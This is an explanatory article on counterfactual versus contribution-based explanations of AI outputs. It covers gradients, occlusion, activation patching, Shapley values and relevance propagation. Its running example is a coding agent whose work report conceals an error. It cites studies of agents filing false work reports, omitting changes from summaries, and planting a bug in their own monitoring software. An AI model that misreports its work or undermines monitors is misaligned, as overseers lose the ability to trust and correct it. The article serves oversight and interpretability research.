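# What would change the output, or what produced it: two kinds of explanation for AI behaviour and which one an overseer needs

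## Two questions that can be asked about one output

People who build, test or supervise artificial intelligence (AI) systems often need to explain a single output. They might ask why a classifier labelled a photograph "car", or why a coding assistant left a failed test out of its report. They can answer by identifying changes to the input, the system or the circumstances that would have led to a different output, or by identifying what led to the actual output, usually giving each factor a share of the credit. The two explanations may involve different factors, even for the same output.

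Most of the systems concerned are neural networks, which are mathematical functions made up of many small units, or neurons, in successive layers. Each neuron multiplies values from the previous layer by numbers called weights, adds up the products and applies a simple non-linear function to the sum. The result, called the neuron's activation, goes on to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a body of data. An image classifier takes a list of pixel values and outputs a score for a category such as "car". A language model takes text and outputs a set of probabilities for the next piece of text. Anyone with access to the network can inspect all of these steps, but large networks have billions of weights, and no single weight explains an output. Researchers therefore explain outputs with attribution methods, which assign scores to inputs or internal parts.

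### Origin in image recognition

Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017) give the best-known wording of the distinction in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, using the example of a network that detects cars. They discuss a common way of scoring pixels that uses the gradient, a list of slopes with one for each input. Each slope is the rate at which the output would change if that input alone changed very slightly. Squaring the slopes gives every pixel a score. They write that someone who computes these scores answers the question "what makes this image more/less a car?" and not the more basic question "what makes this image a car?"

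The squared slopes add up to the squared length of the gradient, which measures how steeply the output changes near the image x. They do not add up to f(x), the score the network gave x. To explain f(x), a method has to split it into shares, one per pixel, that add up to f(x). *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation, which does this by passing the output score backwards through the layers until all of it has reached the pixels.

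The car example predates the 2017 wording. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) distinguished "what speaks for the presence of a car in the image" from the changes that would move the image towards or away from the car category in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*. They found that the two kinds of explanation gave very different results in practice.

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Samek, Wiegand and Müller, 2017) illustrates the difference with a picture of a rooster partly hidden by yellow flowers. The network correctly outputs "rooster". A gradient map would mark the flowers, because changing those pixels to show more of the rooster would probably raise the "rooster" score. But the network's output rests on the red comb and wattle, not on the flowers, which aren't evidence of a rooster.

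Samek, Wiegand and Müller concluded that relevance propagation explains predictions better. To support this, they replaced patches of 5,040 images with random values, starting with the patches each method ranked highest, and recorded how fast the network's score fell. The score fell faster when they followed the order given by relevance propagation. This shows that relevance propagation identified pixels the prediction depended on. But they were evaluating a method for sharing out credit by measuring what happens when the image is changed, so the early evidence already mixed the two questions.

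Two terms distinguish these questions. Counterfactual sensitivity is how much the output would change if a stated feature, component or circumstance were different. Contribution is the share of the actual output that a method credits to a feature or component. The literature uses less consistent terms. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) calls the two families of methods "local" and "global" attribution. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, use "attribution" for both, since gradients, removals and credit-sharing schemes all yield a score per item. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), "Sensitivity" is the name of a requirement that plain gradients fail. Readers therefore have to look up the method to know whether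 an "attribution score" of 0.5 measures sensitivity or contribution. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes confusing the split of a prediction with the effect of an intervention as a major source of misinterpretation in high-stakes domains.

### A function with two inputs

The two answers can differ even for a simple function that is fully known. In *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*, Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), who work on climate and weather data, use the example sin(x1) + cos(x2). When both inputs are 0, the output is 0 + 1 = 1.

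At x1 = x2 = 0, the slope of sin(x1) + cos(x2) with respect to x1 is cos(0) = 1, and the slope with respect to x2 is −sin(0) = 0. If x1 moves from 0 to 0.1, the output rises from 1 to about 1.1. If x2 moves by the same amount, the output falls by only 0.005. So the output responds to small changes in x1 and hardly at all to small changes in x2. But the output's value of 1 comes from the cosine term, which depends on x2, because the sine term is 0.

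The scores also have different units. If the output were a temperature in degrees and the inputs were distances in metres, the slopes would be in degrees per metre and the contributions in degrees. Mamalakis and colleagues regard the two as "equally valuable". The car and rooster papers take a less favourable view of the gradient, treating it as a poor answer to the question of why the network decided as it did, though it is a good answer to the question of what would change the output.

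A slope describes the effect of very small changes only. In the example, moving x2 from 0 to π would drop the output from 1 to −1, so a slope of zero doesn't prove that an input is unimportant. A statement about counterfactual sensitivity therefore has to specify the change it refers to.

To measure a contribution, a method also needs a baseline, which is a reference input or set of inputs. Crediting x2 with the whole output makes sense if the cosine term is zero at the baseline, as it is when x2 = π/2. If the baseline is the point (0, 0) itself, the output equals the baseline output, so there is no difference to attribute.

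*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* has a one-variable example that shows why a baseline is useful. A function rises from 0 to 1 as its input x goes from 0 to 1, and stays flat after that. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so the gradient attributes none of the output to x. But the output rises from 0 to 1 between a baseline of x = 0 and the actual value of x = 2, and since x is the only input, its contribution measured from that baseline is 1.

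The choice of baseline can alter the result without changing what the network does. Mamalakis and colleagues trained a network to decide whether circular or square frames cover more area in a small image, with frame pixels set to 1 and all others to 0. They then subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the first layer so that all predictions stayed the same. The gradient did not change. But several contribution methods that had credited the frames now gave the body of the frames a score of zero, because these methods give no credit to an input whose value is zero. In effect, they compare the image with one in which all pixels are 0, and after the shift 0 was the value of a frame pixel.

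### Looking inside and taking things away

Both questions apply to a network's internal components as well as to its input. Components include neurons, learned features and attention heads (units that move information between positions in a text). Scores for components matter to anyone who wants to know how a model reached its output. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of AI models, scores for input features help with triage and a first audit but are not enough alone to explain the internal computation.

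The most direct way to measure counterfactual sensitivity is ablation, which means removing a feature or component, or setting it to a neutral value, and measuring the change in the output. An investigator might cover a region of an image with a grey square, fix a neuron's activation at zero, or delete a sentence from a language model's instructions and run the model again. Unlike computing a gradient, ablation makes a finite change and needs no calculus. It does require deciding what counts as neutral, which is much the same as choosing a baseline.

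### A model that conceals an error

An overseer is a person, team or monitoring system that must decide what to do about a model's behaviour. Many of the outputs an overseer deals with are reports. AI agents now carry out long programming tasks without step-by-step supervision, and developers often rely on the agent's own account of the work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) checked 435 such accounts against the records of what the agents had done. In 162 of them (37.24%), at least one claim was false or went beyond what the records supported. One agent announced that its change would ensure that certain database tables existed, but its code discarded every command that would have created them. This came out only after the user hit the same errors again.

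A count like this doesn't explain why the agents wrote what they wrote. Yang and colleagues suggest that current training signals may favour correct code and responses that sound complete, while faithful reporting is harder to measure and so harder to reward. Ordinary instructions, such as a request for a brief summary, can also lead a model to leave things out.

Suppose a model makes an error and writes a report that conceals it. Let the output be 1 if the report conceals the error and 0 if the report mentions it. Two pressures could lead the model to conceal the error. Let x1 = 1 if honesty would lower the model's reward, the score that training pushes a model to increase, and let x2 = 1 if the model has been told to write short reports. In this case, x1, x2 and the output are all 1.

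This is compatible with two different models. In the OR version, either reason is enough for the model to conceal the error, and the output is min(1, x1 + x2). In the AND version, the model conceals the error only if both reasons are present, and the output is x1 times x2.

| Honesty would cost reward (x1) | Short reports requested (x2) | Output, OR version | Output, AND version |
|---|---|---|---|
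| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The top row shows what happened. Removing one reason and keeping the other changes the output by 0 in the OR version and by 1 in the AND version. Each reason gets half the credit in both versions if the baseline has neither reason and the method averages over the two orders in which they could be added.

An overseer who has only the half shares therefore cannot tell whether dropping the request for short reports would make the model report the error. It would in the AND version but not in the OR version. Removing one reason at a time distinguishes the two versions, but in the OR version it gives both reasons a score of zero, even though the model would have reported the error if both had been absent.

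Studies of causation have long used this pair of cases, usually with a forest fire as the outcome. *Causes and Explanations* (2013) describes two lit matches. In the "disjunctive" scenario either match is enough to burn down the forest, and in the "conjunctive" scenario both are needed. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) replaces one match with a lightning strike and writes the two cases as the maximum and minimum of the causes, which are equivalent to the OR and AND formulas above when the values are 0 and 1. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) also uses the fire and calls the OR case by its usual name, overdetermination, meaning that several causes are present at once and each would have been enough alone.

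The same pattern occurs in real models. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, warns that removing one factor may seem to have no effect on a model's behaviour until the investigator also removes another. Real cases are also less clear-cut than those in the table. A language model may conceal an error in some runs and report it in others under identical conditions, so investigators repeat the run many times and compare rates of concealment. Whether the concealment counts as deception depends on the definition, and definitions differ on whether what would change the output or what produced it matters.

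### Four decisions for an overseer

Suppose the overseer has found the concealed error. Establishing why the model acted as it did, and in particular whether it meant to, is called model forensics. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes this work as advisory because it supplies facts for decisions that someone else has to make. Four of those decisions matter here.

The overseer has to judge whether the act will recur, and under what conditions. A behaviour may be a stable disposition of the model, or it may depend on a detail of one set-up. In the running example, the developer may be about to use the same model in a product whose instructions ask for long, detailed reports. The developer then needs to know whether those reports will still omit errors.

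Two identical reports can also differ in the intent behind them. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* counts a bad action as misalignment if the system acted despite knowing that it was going against what the user wanted, and as a mistake if the system caused harm without realising it. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) ran simulations in which AI agents had opportunities to act against their operators. In one of them, a model's summary of a job left out a change that the model had made. They note that a model which fails to recognise a harm needs different safeguards from one which recognises it and proceeds.

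Then the overseer must choose a fix that would stop the behaviour. If a model deleted code meant to monitor it because it was confused, a simple filter that holds back destructive commands until a user approves them should be enough, according to *If we had a misalignment warning shot*. If the deletion was deliberate, the model will find a way around the filter, and the developer needs stronger and more expensive measures. Aditya and Gerson make the same point in *Why did my model do that* about a coding agent caught putting a bug into its own monitoring software. For the concealed error, possible fixes include dropping the request for short reports, changing the training so that the model isn't penalised for admitting an error, or both.

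Finally, the overseer may need to know whether the model produced this output in the usual way. A developer who has tested a model on thousands of ordinary tasks has evidence about the internal process that normally produces its reports. That evidence is much less useful for judging a report that came from a different process, even if the report reads like the others. The model in the example may have followed instructions to be brief and written many short reports on jobs where nothing went wrong. The report that conceals the error has the same length and tone, and the overseer has to decide whether the earlier tests apply to it.

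## The case for asking what would change the output

This approach rests on an idea David Hume stated in 1748, that without the cause, the effect would not have happened. David Lewis's *Causation* (1973) developed it into what is still the best-known theory of its kind, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*. The theory's central definition, as Baltimore (2011) states it, is that for two distinct events c and e that both happened, e causally depends on c if and only if e would not have occurred without c.

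The definition applies only to distinct events. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, notes that "If I were in Berlin, I would be in Germany" is true but does not describe a cause, since being in Berlin is already a way of being in Germany. The request for short reports and the concealed error are distinct events, so the concealment causally depends on the request if the model would have reported the error without the request.

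Lewis did not think this test finds every cause. He also counted c as a cause of e if a chain of dependences links them. In *Causation as Influence* (2004), he conceded that the simplest counterfactual analysis fails when a backup cause would have produced the effect anyway.

The philosopher James Woodward (1997) holds that explaining something means tracing what it depends on. Woodward (2000) adds that explanatory relationships are those that people could in principle use for "manipulation and control". Nobody has to be able to make a given change in practice, as long as the explanation correctly describes what would happen if someone did. In *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, Franklin-Hall (2016) summarises the view as the claim that causal information explains because it answers "what-if-things-had-been-different" questions.

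Two features of Woodward's account suit AI systems. First, a relationship can explain even if it has exceptions and holds only within a limited domain, as most regularities in a language model's behaviour do. Second, the variables can be at any level of detail. Franklin-Hall notes that high-level factors meet Woodward's condition just as well as fine-grained physical ones, so an instruction to be brief can explain an output as legitimately as a neuron's activation can. She adds that the early versions of the account give no reason to prefer the high-level explanation.

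### Gradients

The gradient shows what an output depends on with less computation than any other method. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) proposed it in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* as an explanation for any classifier that outputs a probability p(x). Their "explanation vector" for an input x0 is the gradient of p at x0. The sign of each component shows whether increasing that feature would raise or lower the probability. They say the vector shows how a data point would have to move to change its label.

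One test used measurements of iris flowers, with a classifier that separated the species *versicolor* from two others. The gradients showed that one of the other species differed from *versicolor* by having smaller petals and the other by having larger ones. A single ranking of features for the whole data set would have listed petal size as important without showing these opposite directions. In another test, a model predicted whether chemical compounds cause mutations. Adding an epoxide group generally raised the predicted risk, but for steroids the gradient was just below zero. Chemists already knew that this effect does not occur in steroids.

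Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the gradient to image networks. They started from the case where the score for a category is a weighted sum of the pixels, S(I) = w·I + b, so that the size of each weight gives the importance of its pixel. A deep network's score is not a weighted sum, but close to a particular image I0 a weighted sum approximates it:

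S(I) ≈ w·I + b, where w is the gradient of S at I0.

A pixel's score is the absolute value of its entry in w, or the largest of its three absolute values in a colour image. High scores mark the pixels that "need to be changed the least to affect the class score the most". One backward pass through the network gives every pixel's score.

The approximation is accurate only near I0, and users of the method accept this limit. At a peak in the probability, for example, the gradient is zero even for features that matter. Baehrens and colleagues suggest using second derivatives there, which can be used to identify the features that matter but not the direction in which to change them. If the function is flat around the point, second derivatives don't help either.

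### Covering parts of the input

Occlusion, a form of ablation, makes a larger change. To test whether a network recognised an object or relied on its surroundings, Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, moved a grey square across an image and recorded the network's output at each position. One photograph showed a pomeranian with a ball. The network output "pomeranian" for most positions of the square, but "tennis ball" when the square covered the dog's face and left the ball visible.

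The score for each position is a subtraction:

score of a region = f(image) − f(image with the region covered).

*Grad-CAM* (2016) uses this formula to map the evidence for "tiger cat" in a picture of a cat and a dog. A region gets a positive value if covering it lowered the network's "tiger cat" score, and a negative value if covering it raised that score, possibly because the region shows something the network confuses with a cat. The same subtraction works for text. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a course page on attribution methods, gives it as p − p_i, where p is the probability of the original output and p_i is its probability after removing the i-th token, or piece of text. This takes one extra run of the model per token.

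Another of Zeiler and Fergus's images, of a car with writing on it, shows why advocates of this approach want to make changes and not just look at what is active in the network. The most active feature in the network's fifth layer responded to the writing, but the output changed most when the square covered a wheel.

### The smallest change that flips a decision

Occlusion starts with a change and measures its effect on the output. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell start with the output they want and search for the smallest change to the input that would produce it. In their standard example, a lender refuses someone a loan because their annual income is £30,000, but would have granted it if their income had been £45,000.

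For an input x and a desired output y′, the method looks for a new input x′ that makes this sum as small as possible:

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalises outputs that are far from y′, and d measures how far x′ is from x. The number λ sets the balance between them. The procedure finds the best x′ for one value of λ, then raises λ and repeats until f(x′) is close enough to y′. This is much like training a network, except that the weights stay fixed and the input changes.

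Wachter and colleagues recommend measuring distance by adding up the changes in all features, each divided by how much that feature typically varies in the data. This tends to produce answers that change only one or two features, which makes them easy to put into words. They also recommend giving people several different answers, because the smallest change may involve something the person cannot alter.

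### Swapping a value inside the network

Activation patching applies the same reasoning to components. It replaces a component's value with the value that component takes on another input, and measures the change in the output. Mueller explains the procedure with subject-verb agreement. A language model should continue "The manager" with "is" and "The managers" with "are". The two prompts differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural, so if a component's value affects the choice of verb, it probably has something to do with that distinction.

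The investigator first runs the model on "The managers" and stores the value of one component, such as an attention head. The investigator then runs the model on "The manager" and records y, the probability of "are" minus the probability of "is". Finally, the investigator runs "The manager" again, but replaces that component's value with the stored one and lets the rest of the network compute as usual. The change in y is called the component's indirect effect because it measures how changing the prompt affects the output through that component.

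In an invented example, the normal run on "The manager" gives "is" a probability of 0.6 and "are" 0.1, so y = −0.5. With the plural value in place, "is" falls to 0.3 and "are" rises to 0.4, so y = 0.1 and the indirect effect is 0.6. If "The managers" gives "are" 0.6 and "is" 0.1, changing the whole prompt moves y by 1.0, so overwriting a single component produces more than half of that change. An indirect effect near zero would mean that, for this pair of prompts, the choice of verb does not depend on this component alone.

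When a task has no natural second prompt, an investigator can instead set the component to its average value over a sample of ordinary text, or to zero. Mueller notes that researchers generally regard zero as an unprincipled choice unless it is the component's normal resting value.

### Importance scores and decisions

Many systems make decisions by comparing a score with a threshold. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, argue that methods which divide a score among the features can mislead people about the decision. They define an explanation as a set of features where resetting all of them to chosen replacement values changes the decision, but resetting only some of them does not. One decision can have several such explanations.

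Their first example has three features, A1, A2 and A3, all equal to 1, with 0 as the replacement value. The score is

A1 + A2 + 10·A1·A3 + 10·A2·A3 = 22,

and the decision is 1 if the score is at least 1, and 0 otherwise. They compare their approach with SHAP, a widely used attribution method based on Shapley values. A Shapley value is a contribution: it starts with every feature at its replacement value, switches the features to their actual values one at a time, and averages the change that each feature makes over all possible orders. For three features there are six orders.

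| Position of A3 in the order | Score before and after adding A3 | Decision before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Last (two orders) | 2, then 22 | 1, then 1 |
| Second (two orders) | 1, then 11 | 1, then 1 |
| First (two orders) | 0, then 0 | 0, then 0 |

A3 adds 20 to the score in two orders, 10 in two orders and nothing in two, so its Shapley value is 10. A1 and A2 get 6 each. A3 therefore has the largest importance weight, but changing it never reverses the decision. If A1 or A2 is present, the score is high enough without A3, and if both are absent, A3 adds nothing.

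Computing the Shapley values for the decision instead of the score solves the problem in this example, where A3 then gets zero, but not in general. In another of the paper's examples, A3 gets a Shapley value of zero for the decision even though removing it alone flips the decision, because adding it helps in some orders and hurts in others, and the effects cancel out.

The same problem arose with realistic data. Fernández-Loría and colleagues trained a model on loans from the lending platform Lending Club and simulated a lender that refused applicants whose predicted risk of default was above 23%. For one refused applicant, they allowed only the loan amount and the annual income to change. SHAP gave each a weight of 0.5, and changing either to the average would have got the loan approved. When they lowered the threshold by 2.5 percentage points, the applicant would have had to change both,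 but the weights were still 0.5 each. In terms of the concealed-error table, the refusal fits the AND version under the first threshold and the OR version under the stricter one.

These examples count against reading a weight as an instruction about what to change, but they don't show that the weights are wrong. Fernández-Loría and colleagues acknowledge that such methods weren't designed to explain decisions. A3 matters to the score, which would fall from 22 to 2 without it, and a lender that used the score to set an interest rate would want to know that.

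### Predicting the model's answers to other questions

Explanations also come as sentences, often written by the model itself. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) proposes judging them by counterfactual simulatability, which is how well an explanation lets a person predict the model's outputs on changed inputs. If a model answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to answer "yes" for penguins too. If the model answers "no" for penguins, the explanation has misled the reader about the model.

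The measure has two parts, precision and generality. For each explanation, a language model writes related questions, and human judges decide what answer, if any, the explanation implies for each. Precision is the fraction of questions with an implied answer on which the model being explained gives that answer. Generality is one minus the average similarity between those questions, so it is high if the explanation covers very different cases.

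GPT-4, a leading model at the time, said that it is hard to get a bacon, lettuce and tomato sandwich in Casablanca because pork is not commonly eaten in Morocco. The explanation was sensible and factually correct, but GPT-4 answered no when asked whether pork belly is hard to find there. Across a set of yes-or-no questions, the explanations of GPT-4 and its predecessor GPT-3.5 had a precision of about 80%. People's ratings of an explanation's plausibility had almost no correlation with its precision (0.012, where 1 would be a perfect match). Training models to write explanations that people like may therefore not make the explanations better at predicting behaviour.

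To check the measure, Chen and colleagues had the models generate explanations for the answer they had not chosen. Precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, so the measure separates good explanations from bad ones. But it depends on human judgement, and the judges agreed only moderately about what an explanation implied.

A reader might also predict the model's answers correctly without any explanation. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) accounts for this by having a predictor guess twice, first from the original question, the model's answer and the new question, and then with the explanation added. The explanation gets credit only for the improvement. Counterfactual simulatability is still used as a standard for current models, for instance in Karvonen, Ong and colleagues' *Would This Change Your Answer?* (2026).

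A complete list of a network's weights would fail this standard. The weights determine every output, but as Chen and colleagues point out, no person could use the list to predict what the model will do next.

### Why this suits an overseer

Claims about what would change an output are easy to check. Fernández-Loría and colleagues note that anyone who can run a computer system can change its inputs and observe the result. Historians and doctors, by contrast, can rarely repeat an event with one factor removed. The usual method for language models is the prompt edit, which means changing the model's instructions or surroundings and rerunning it to measure how often a behaviour occurs. In the running example, the overseer can restore the coding session to the point just before the report, delete the request for brevity, run the model fifty times and count how many reports mention the error.

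Karvonen and colleagues report that the language model Gemma misstated the range of a small random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. The function's two parameters were named "max" and "min", which did not match how the code used them. When the parameters were named "a" and "b" instead, the error appeared in 1 of 30 responses. The claim that the names misled the model thus passed a test it could have failed.

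An edit that changes the output is often a fix, or at least suggests one. Whoever maintains the function above can rename the parameters. Wachter and colleagues were thinking of loan applicants who want to know what to do differently next time, and a developer choosing between a new prompt and a new round of training is in a similar position. Not every true dependence is useful in this way. Fernández-Loría and colleagues imagine a system that warns a man about his risk of a heart attack and would not have done so if he were a woman. They let the user rate how hard each change would be, so that the search first tries changes someone could make, such as new daily habits. An overseer could rate rewording the instructions as easy and retraining as hard.

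None of this requires a theory of how the network works inside. Wachter and colleagues used a toy network with 941 weights in one experiment, and the large networks of 2017 already had more than ten million. They doubt that anyone could explain the logic of such a system to a layperson, because human working memory holds around seven items. Anyone who can run the model can test a prompt edit, including an outside auditor or a customer. Activation patching requires access to the network's internal values, but the investigator can measure a component's indirect effect before knowing what the component represents.

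### Choosing the alternative

Every method described here compares the actual case with an alternative that someone has to choose, as advocates of these methods acknowledge. For gradients, the alternative is always a very small change, but for the other methods, the choice of alternative can determine the answer.

Wachter and colleagues demonstrate this with a network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race. For one student with a grade average of 3.1 and an exam score of 39, the network predicted a result slightly above the mean. They searched for the smallest change that would bring the prediction down to the mean. With ordinary squared distance, the search lowered the grade average to 1.5 and left the exam score almost unchanged. With their recommended distance, it kept the grade average at 3.1 and lowered the exam score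 to 34. For another student, squared distance produced a grade average of −1.6, which is impossible.

The replacement values in the loan study had a similar effect. One refused applicant had asked for $16,122 more than the average borrower, and resetting the loan amount to the average would have got the loan approved. Fernández-Loría and colleagues then replaced the average with the value they would expect for an applicant who was similar in other respects and whom the system would approve. Compared with these new values, the amount was only $123 too high and the income was $32,568 too low, and income became the sole explanation. They think the right choice of replacement depends on who is asking, and that developers and experts in the field should make it.

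The alternative should also be something that could really occur. Tiny, carefully chosen changes, barely visible to people, can make a network label a photograph completely differently. Under the formula above, which looks for the smallest change, these count as excellent explanations. Wachter and colleagues suspect that the altered images lie just outside the range of real photographs, and they advise against relying on their method for images until researchers can describe that range better. Deleting words from a prompt can likewise leave text that no user would write. One remedy, described on the Bau Lab page, is to replace a word with a plausible alternative.

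Chen and colleagues raise the same issue for simulatability. A precision of 80% applies to the questions a language model happened to write. The researchers say users and developers should decide which questions matter to them. For the overseer of a coding agent, these questions would cover the kinds of job the agent will do next.

Finally, a single alternative shows only some of what an output depends on. In the law school experiment, the smallest changes for black students included changing their race to white, so the network's predictions for them depended on race. The smallest changes for white students did not change race. Wachter and colleagues warn that this is no evidence that race was irrelevant to those predictions, because the search stops at the nearest change that works. Similarly, if deleting the request for brevity makes the model report its error, the overseer learns that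 the request mattered, but the fear of losing reward may also have mattered.

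## The case for asking what produced the output

Rerunning the model without the request for short reports shows how it behaves when the request is missing. An overseer may instead want to know what led the model to conceal the error in the original run. This is a question about a single past event, and some philosophers think it calls for a different idea of causation.

Ned Hall, in *Two Concepts of Causation* (2004), argues that the word "cause" stands for two relations. One is dependence, as in the simplest form of Lewis's test. The other is production, in which one event helps to bring about another. The two usually coincide, so the difference is easy to overlook.

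The two kinds of explanation differ when Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. Billy's would have shattered it a moment later, so the shattering doesn't depend on Suzy's throw, yet her throw is clearly a cause of it and Billy's isn't. Philosophers call this preemption, where one cause brings about the effect and a backup would have done so otherwise.

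A defender of the dependence test might reply that Suzy's throw affected exactly when and how the bottle broke. Hall answers with a variant suggested by the philosopher Stephen Yablo. Billy now throws a "Smart Rock" with an onboard computer, which would correct for any deviation in Suzy's throw so that the bottle breaks in the same way at the same time. Suzy's throw is perfect, so the Smart Rock never acts. She still broke the bottle, even though nothing about the shattering depends on her throw.

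In the opposite case, an outcome depends on an event that did not help produce it. Suzy is flying a bomber, and Billy, hundreds of miles away, shoots down an enemy pilot who would otherwise have attacked her. The bombing would not have happened without Billy's shot, but no chain of events runs from his plane to hers.

Hall thinks production has three features that dependence lacks. If a produces b and b produces c, then a produces c. Production also runs through a continuous series of intermediate events. Finally, the process and the laws of nature determine whether one event produces another, regardless of what else happens nearby. Suzy's throw produces the shattering whether or not Billy is present. If this is right, an investigator should be able to find what produced an output by examining the run, without knowing what backups the model had.

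On this view, an omission, such as a failure to mention something, cannot produce anything or be produced. It can only depend on other things or have other things depend on it. This is awkward for the running example, in which the report omits a sentence about the error. Strictly, an overseer can trace only what produced the words that the report does contain.

### A quantity that passes from cause to effect

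Salmon (1994), in *Causality without Counterfactuals*, gives a physical account of what connects a cause to its effect. He builds on the philosopher Phil Dowe's proposal that a causal interaction occurs when two objects' paths meet and the objects exchange a conserved quantity, such as momentum or electric charge. An object transmits such a quantity between interactions if it has the quantity at every stage and exchanges none of it along the way.

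Suppose a baseball and a nitrogen molecule hit a window at almost the same moment, and the window shatters. Salmon wants to explain why the ball was the cause without using counterfactuals, such as that the window would have survived the molecule alone, so he compares momentum. The ball's momentum before the collision is about equal to the combined momentum of the ball and the pieces of glass afterwards. The molecule's momentum is far too small to account for the moving glass.

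Transmission also distinguishes causal processes from things that only look like them. When a rotating lamp moves a spot of light around a circular wall, each patch of wall the spot crosses receives energy. But that energy comes from the lamp, not from the previous patch, so the moving spot is not a causal process.

Several attribution methods treat the output as a fixed total, much as physicists treat momentum as conserved, and work out how much of it came from each input. But physicists have evidence that momentum is conserved, whereas the total in an attribution method stays constant because researchers designed the method that way.

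### Taylor decomposition

Taylor decomposition splits the output with the same tool that Simonyan and colleagues used, a weighted sum that approximates the network near one point. The difference is in the choice of point. Bach and colleagues note that the gradient at an input x has no direct relationship to the output f(x). It may point towards a nearby peak where the classification is the same, which doesn't help to explain why the network chose that classification. They therefore take the slopes at a root point x̃, an input close to x for which f(x̃) = 0 and the classifier is undecided. The relevance of feature i is

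R_i = (slope of f with respect to x_i at x̃) × (x_i − x̃_i).

These scores add up to f(x) only approximately, because the weighted sum leaves out the curvature of the function. The method also needs a root point, and one suggestion is to search for it along the line between x and an input that the network classifies the other way.

Some networks have neither problem. If the neurons add no constants and output zero whenever their weighted sum is negative, doubling the input doubles the output. Montavon and colleagues show that a root point then lies arbitrarily close to zero, in a region where the approximation is exact. The score simplifies to R_i = slope × x_i, so a feature is relevant if it is present in the input and the network reacts to it.

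If f = 3x1 + x2, with x1 = 1 and x2 = 2, the output is 5. The slopes are 3 and 1, and the relevance scores are 3 and 2, which add up to the output. Squaring the slopes gives 9 and 1, whatever the values of x1 and x2.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Relevance propagation splits the output in stages, using the network's own layers. It gives the output neuron a relevance equal to f(x). Each neuron k then divides its relevance R_k among the neurons j that feed into it, and each of those adds up what it receives:

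R_k = sum of the shares that k sends to its inputs
R_j = sum of the shares that j receives

Together these rules keep the total score the same in every layer, so the input scores add up to f(x). Montavon and colleagues compare this to an electrical circuit, where the current flowing into each junction equals the current flowing out. The currents measured at the other ends of the circuit therefore add up to the current injected at one end.

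The rules don't determine how large each share should be. A natural choice is to divide R_k in proportion to what each input added to neuron k's sum during the actual run, which is its activation times its weight. The following small network has two inputs and two neurons, A and B:

A = max(0, 2x1 + x2)
B = max(0, 3x2 − x1)
output = A + B

With x1 = 1 and x2 = 2, A is 4, B is 5 and the output is 9. Each input contributes 2 to A, while x1 contributes −1 to B and x2 contributes 6.

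| | Relevance | Share sent to x1 | Share sent to x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Neuron B | 5 | −1 | 6 |
| Total | 9 | 1 | 8 |

Another common rule sends relevance only along positive weights, so B sends all 5 to x2, and the totals become 2 and 7. Under both rules, the totals add up to 9.

Bach and colleagues presented relevance propagation as a set of constraints that many rules can satisfy. They showed that conservation alone does not make the shares unique or even meaningful. One rule that obeys it gives every input's share the same sign as the output, so no input can count as evidence against the prediction.

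The method has an advantage when two inputs support the output almost equally. Montavon and colleagues built a small network that outputs the larger of two numbers, max(x1, x2). At x1 = 1 and x2 = 0.9, the gradient is 1 for x1 and 0 for x2. If the two values are swapped, the gradients swap too. Applying the positive-weights rule to their network gives shares of 0.55 and 0.45, which move smoothly to 0.5 each as the inputs become equal. The gradient is correct that a small change to the smaller number would not affect the output, but the shares show that the network had two strong inputs.

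### Shapley values

Shapley values come from a 1953 paper in game theory. Fernández-Loría and colleagues used them as their example of a contribution that can mislead people about decisions, but the method has a clear rationale. Whatever order the features are added in, the changes in the output add up to the full difference between the output and the baseline output. A feature's Shapley value is its average change over all orders, so the Shapley values also add up to that difference, a property called completeness.

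For the concealed error, with neither reason present at the baseline, there are only two orders to consider.

| | x1 adds, OR version | x2 adds, OR version | x1 adds, AND version | x2 adds, AND version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 first | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| x2 first | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

For each order, the credit goes to whichever reason comes first in the OR version and whichever comes last in the AND version. Averaged over the orders, each reason gets the same credit in both versions.

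Anyone using the method must decide what it means for a feature to be absent. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* distinguishes two main options. One is to replace the feature with a reference value and leave everything else alone. The other is to average over the cases in the data that share the features added so far. For the request for short reports, the first option deletes the sentence from the session, while the second looks at typical sessions without such a request, which might also involve larger jobs or other users. The two options agree in general only if the features are statistically independent.

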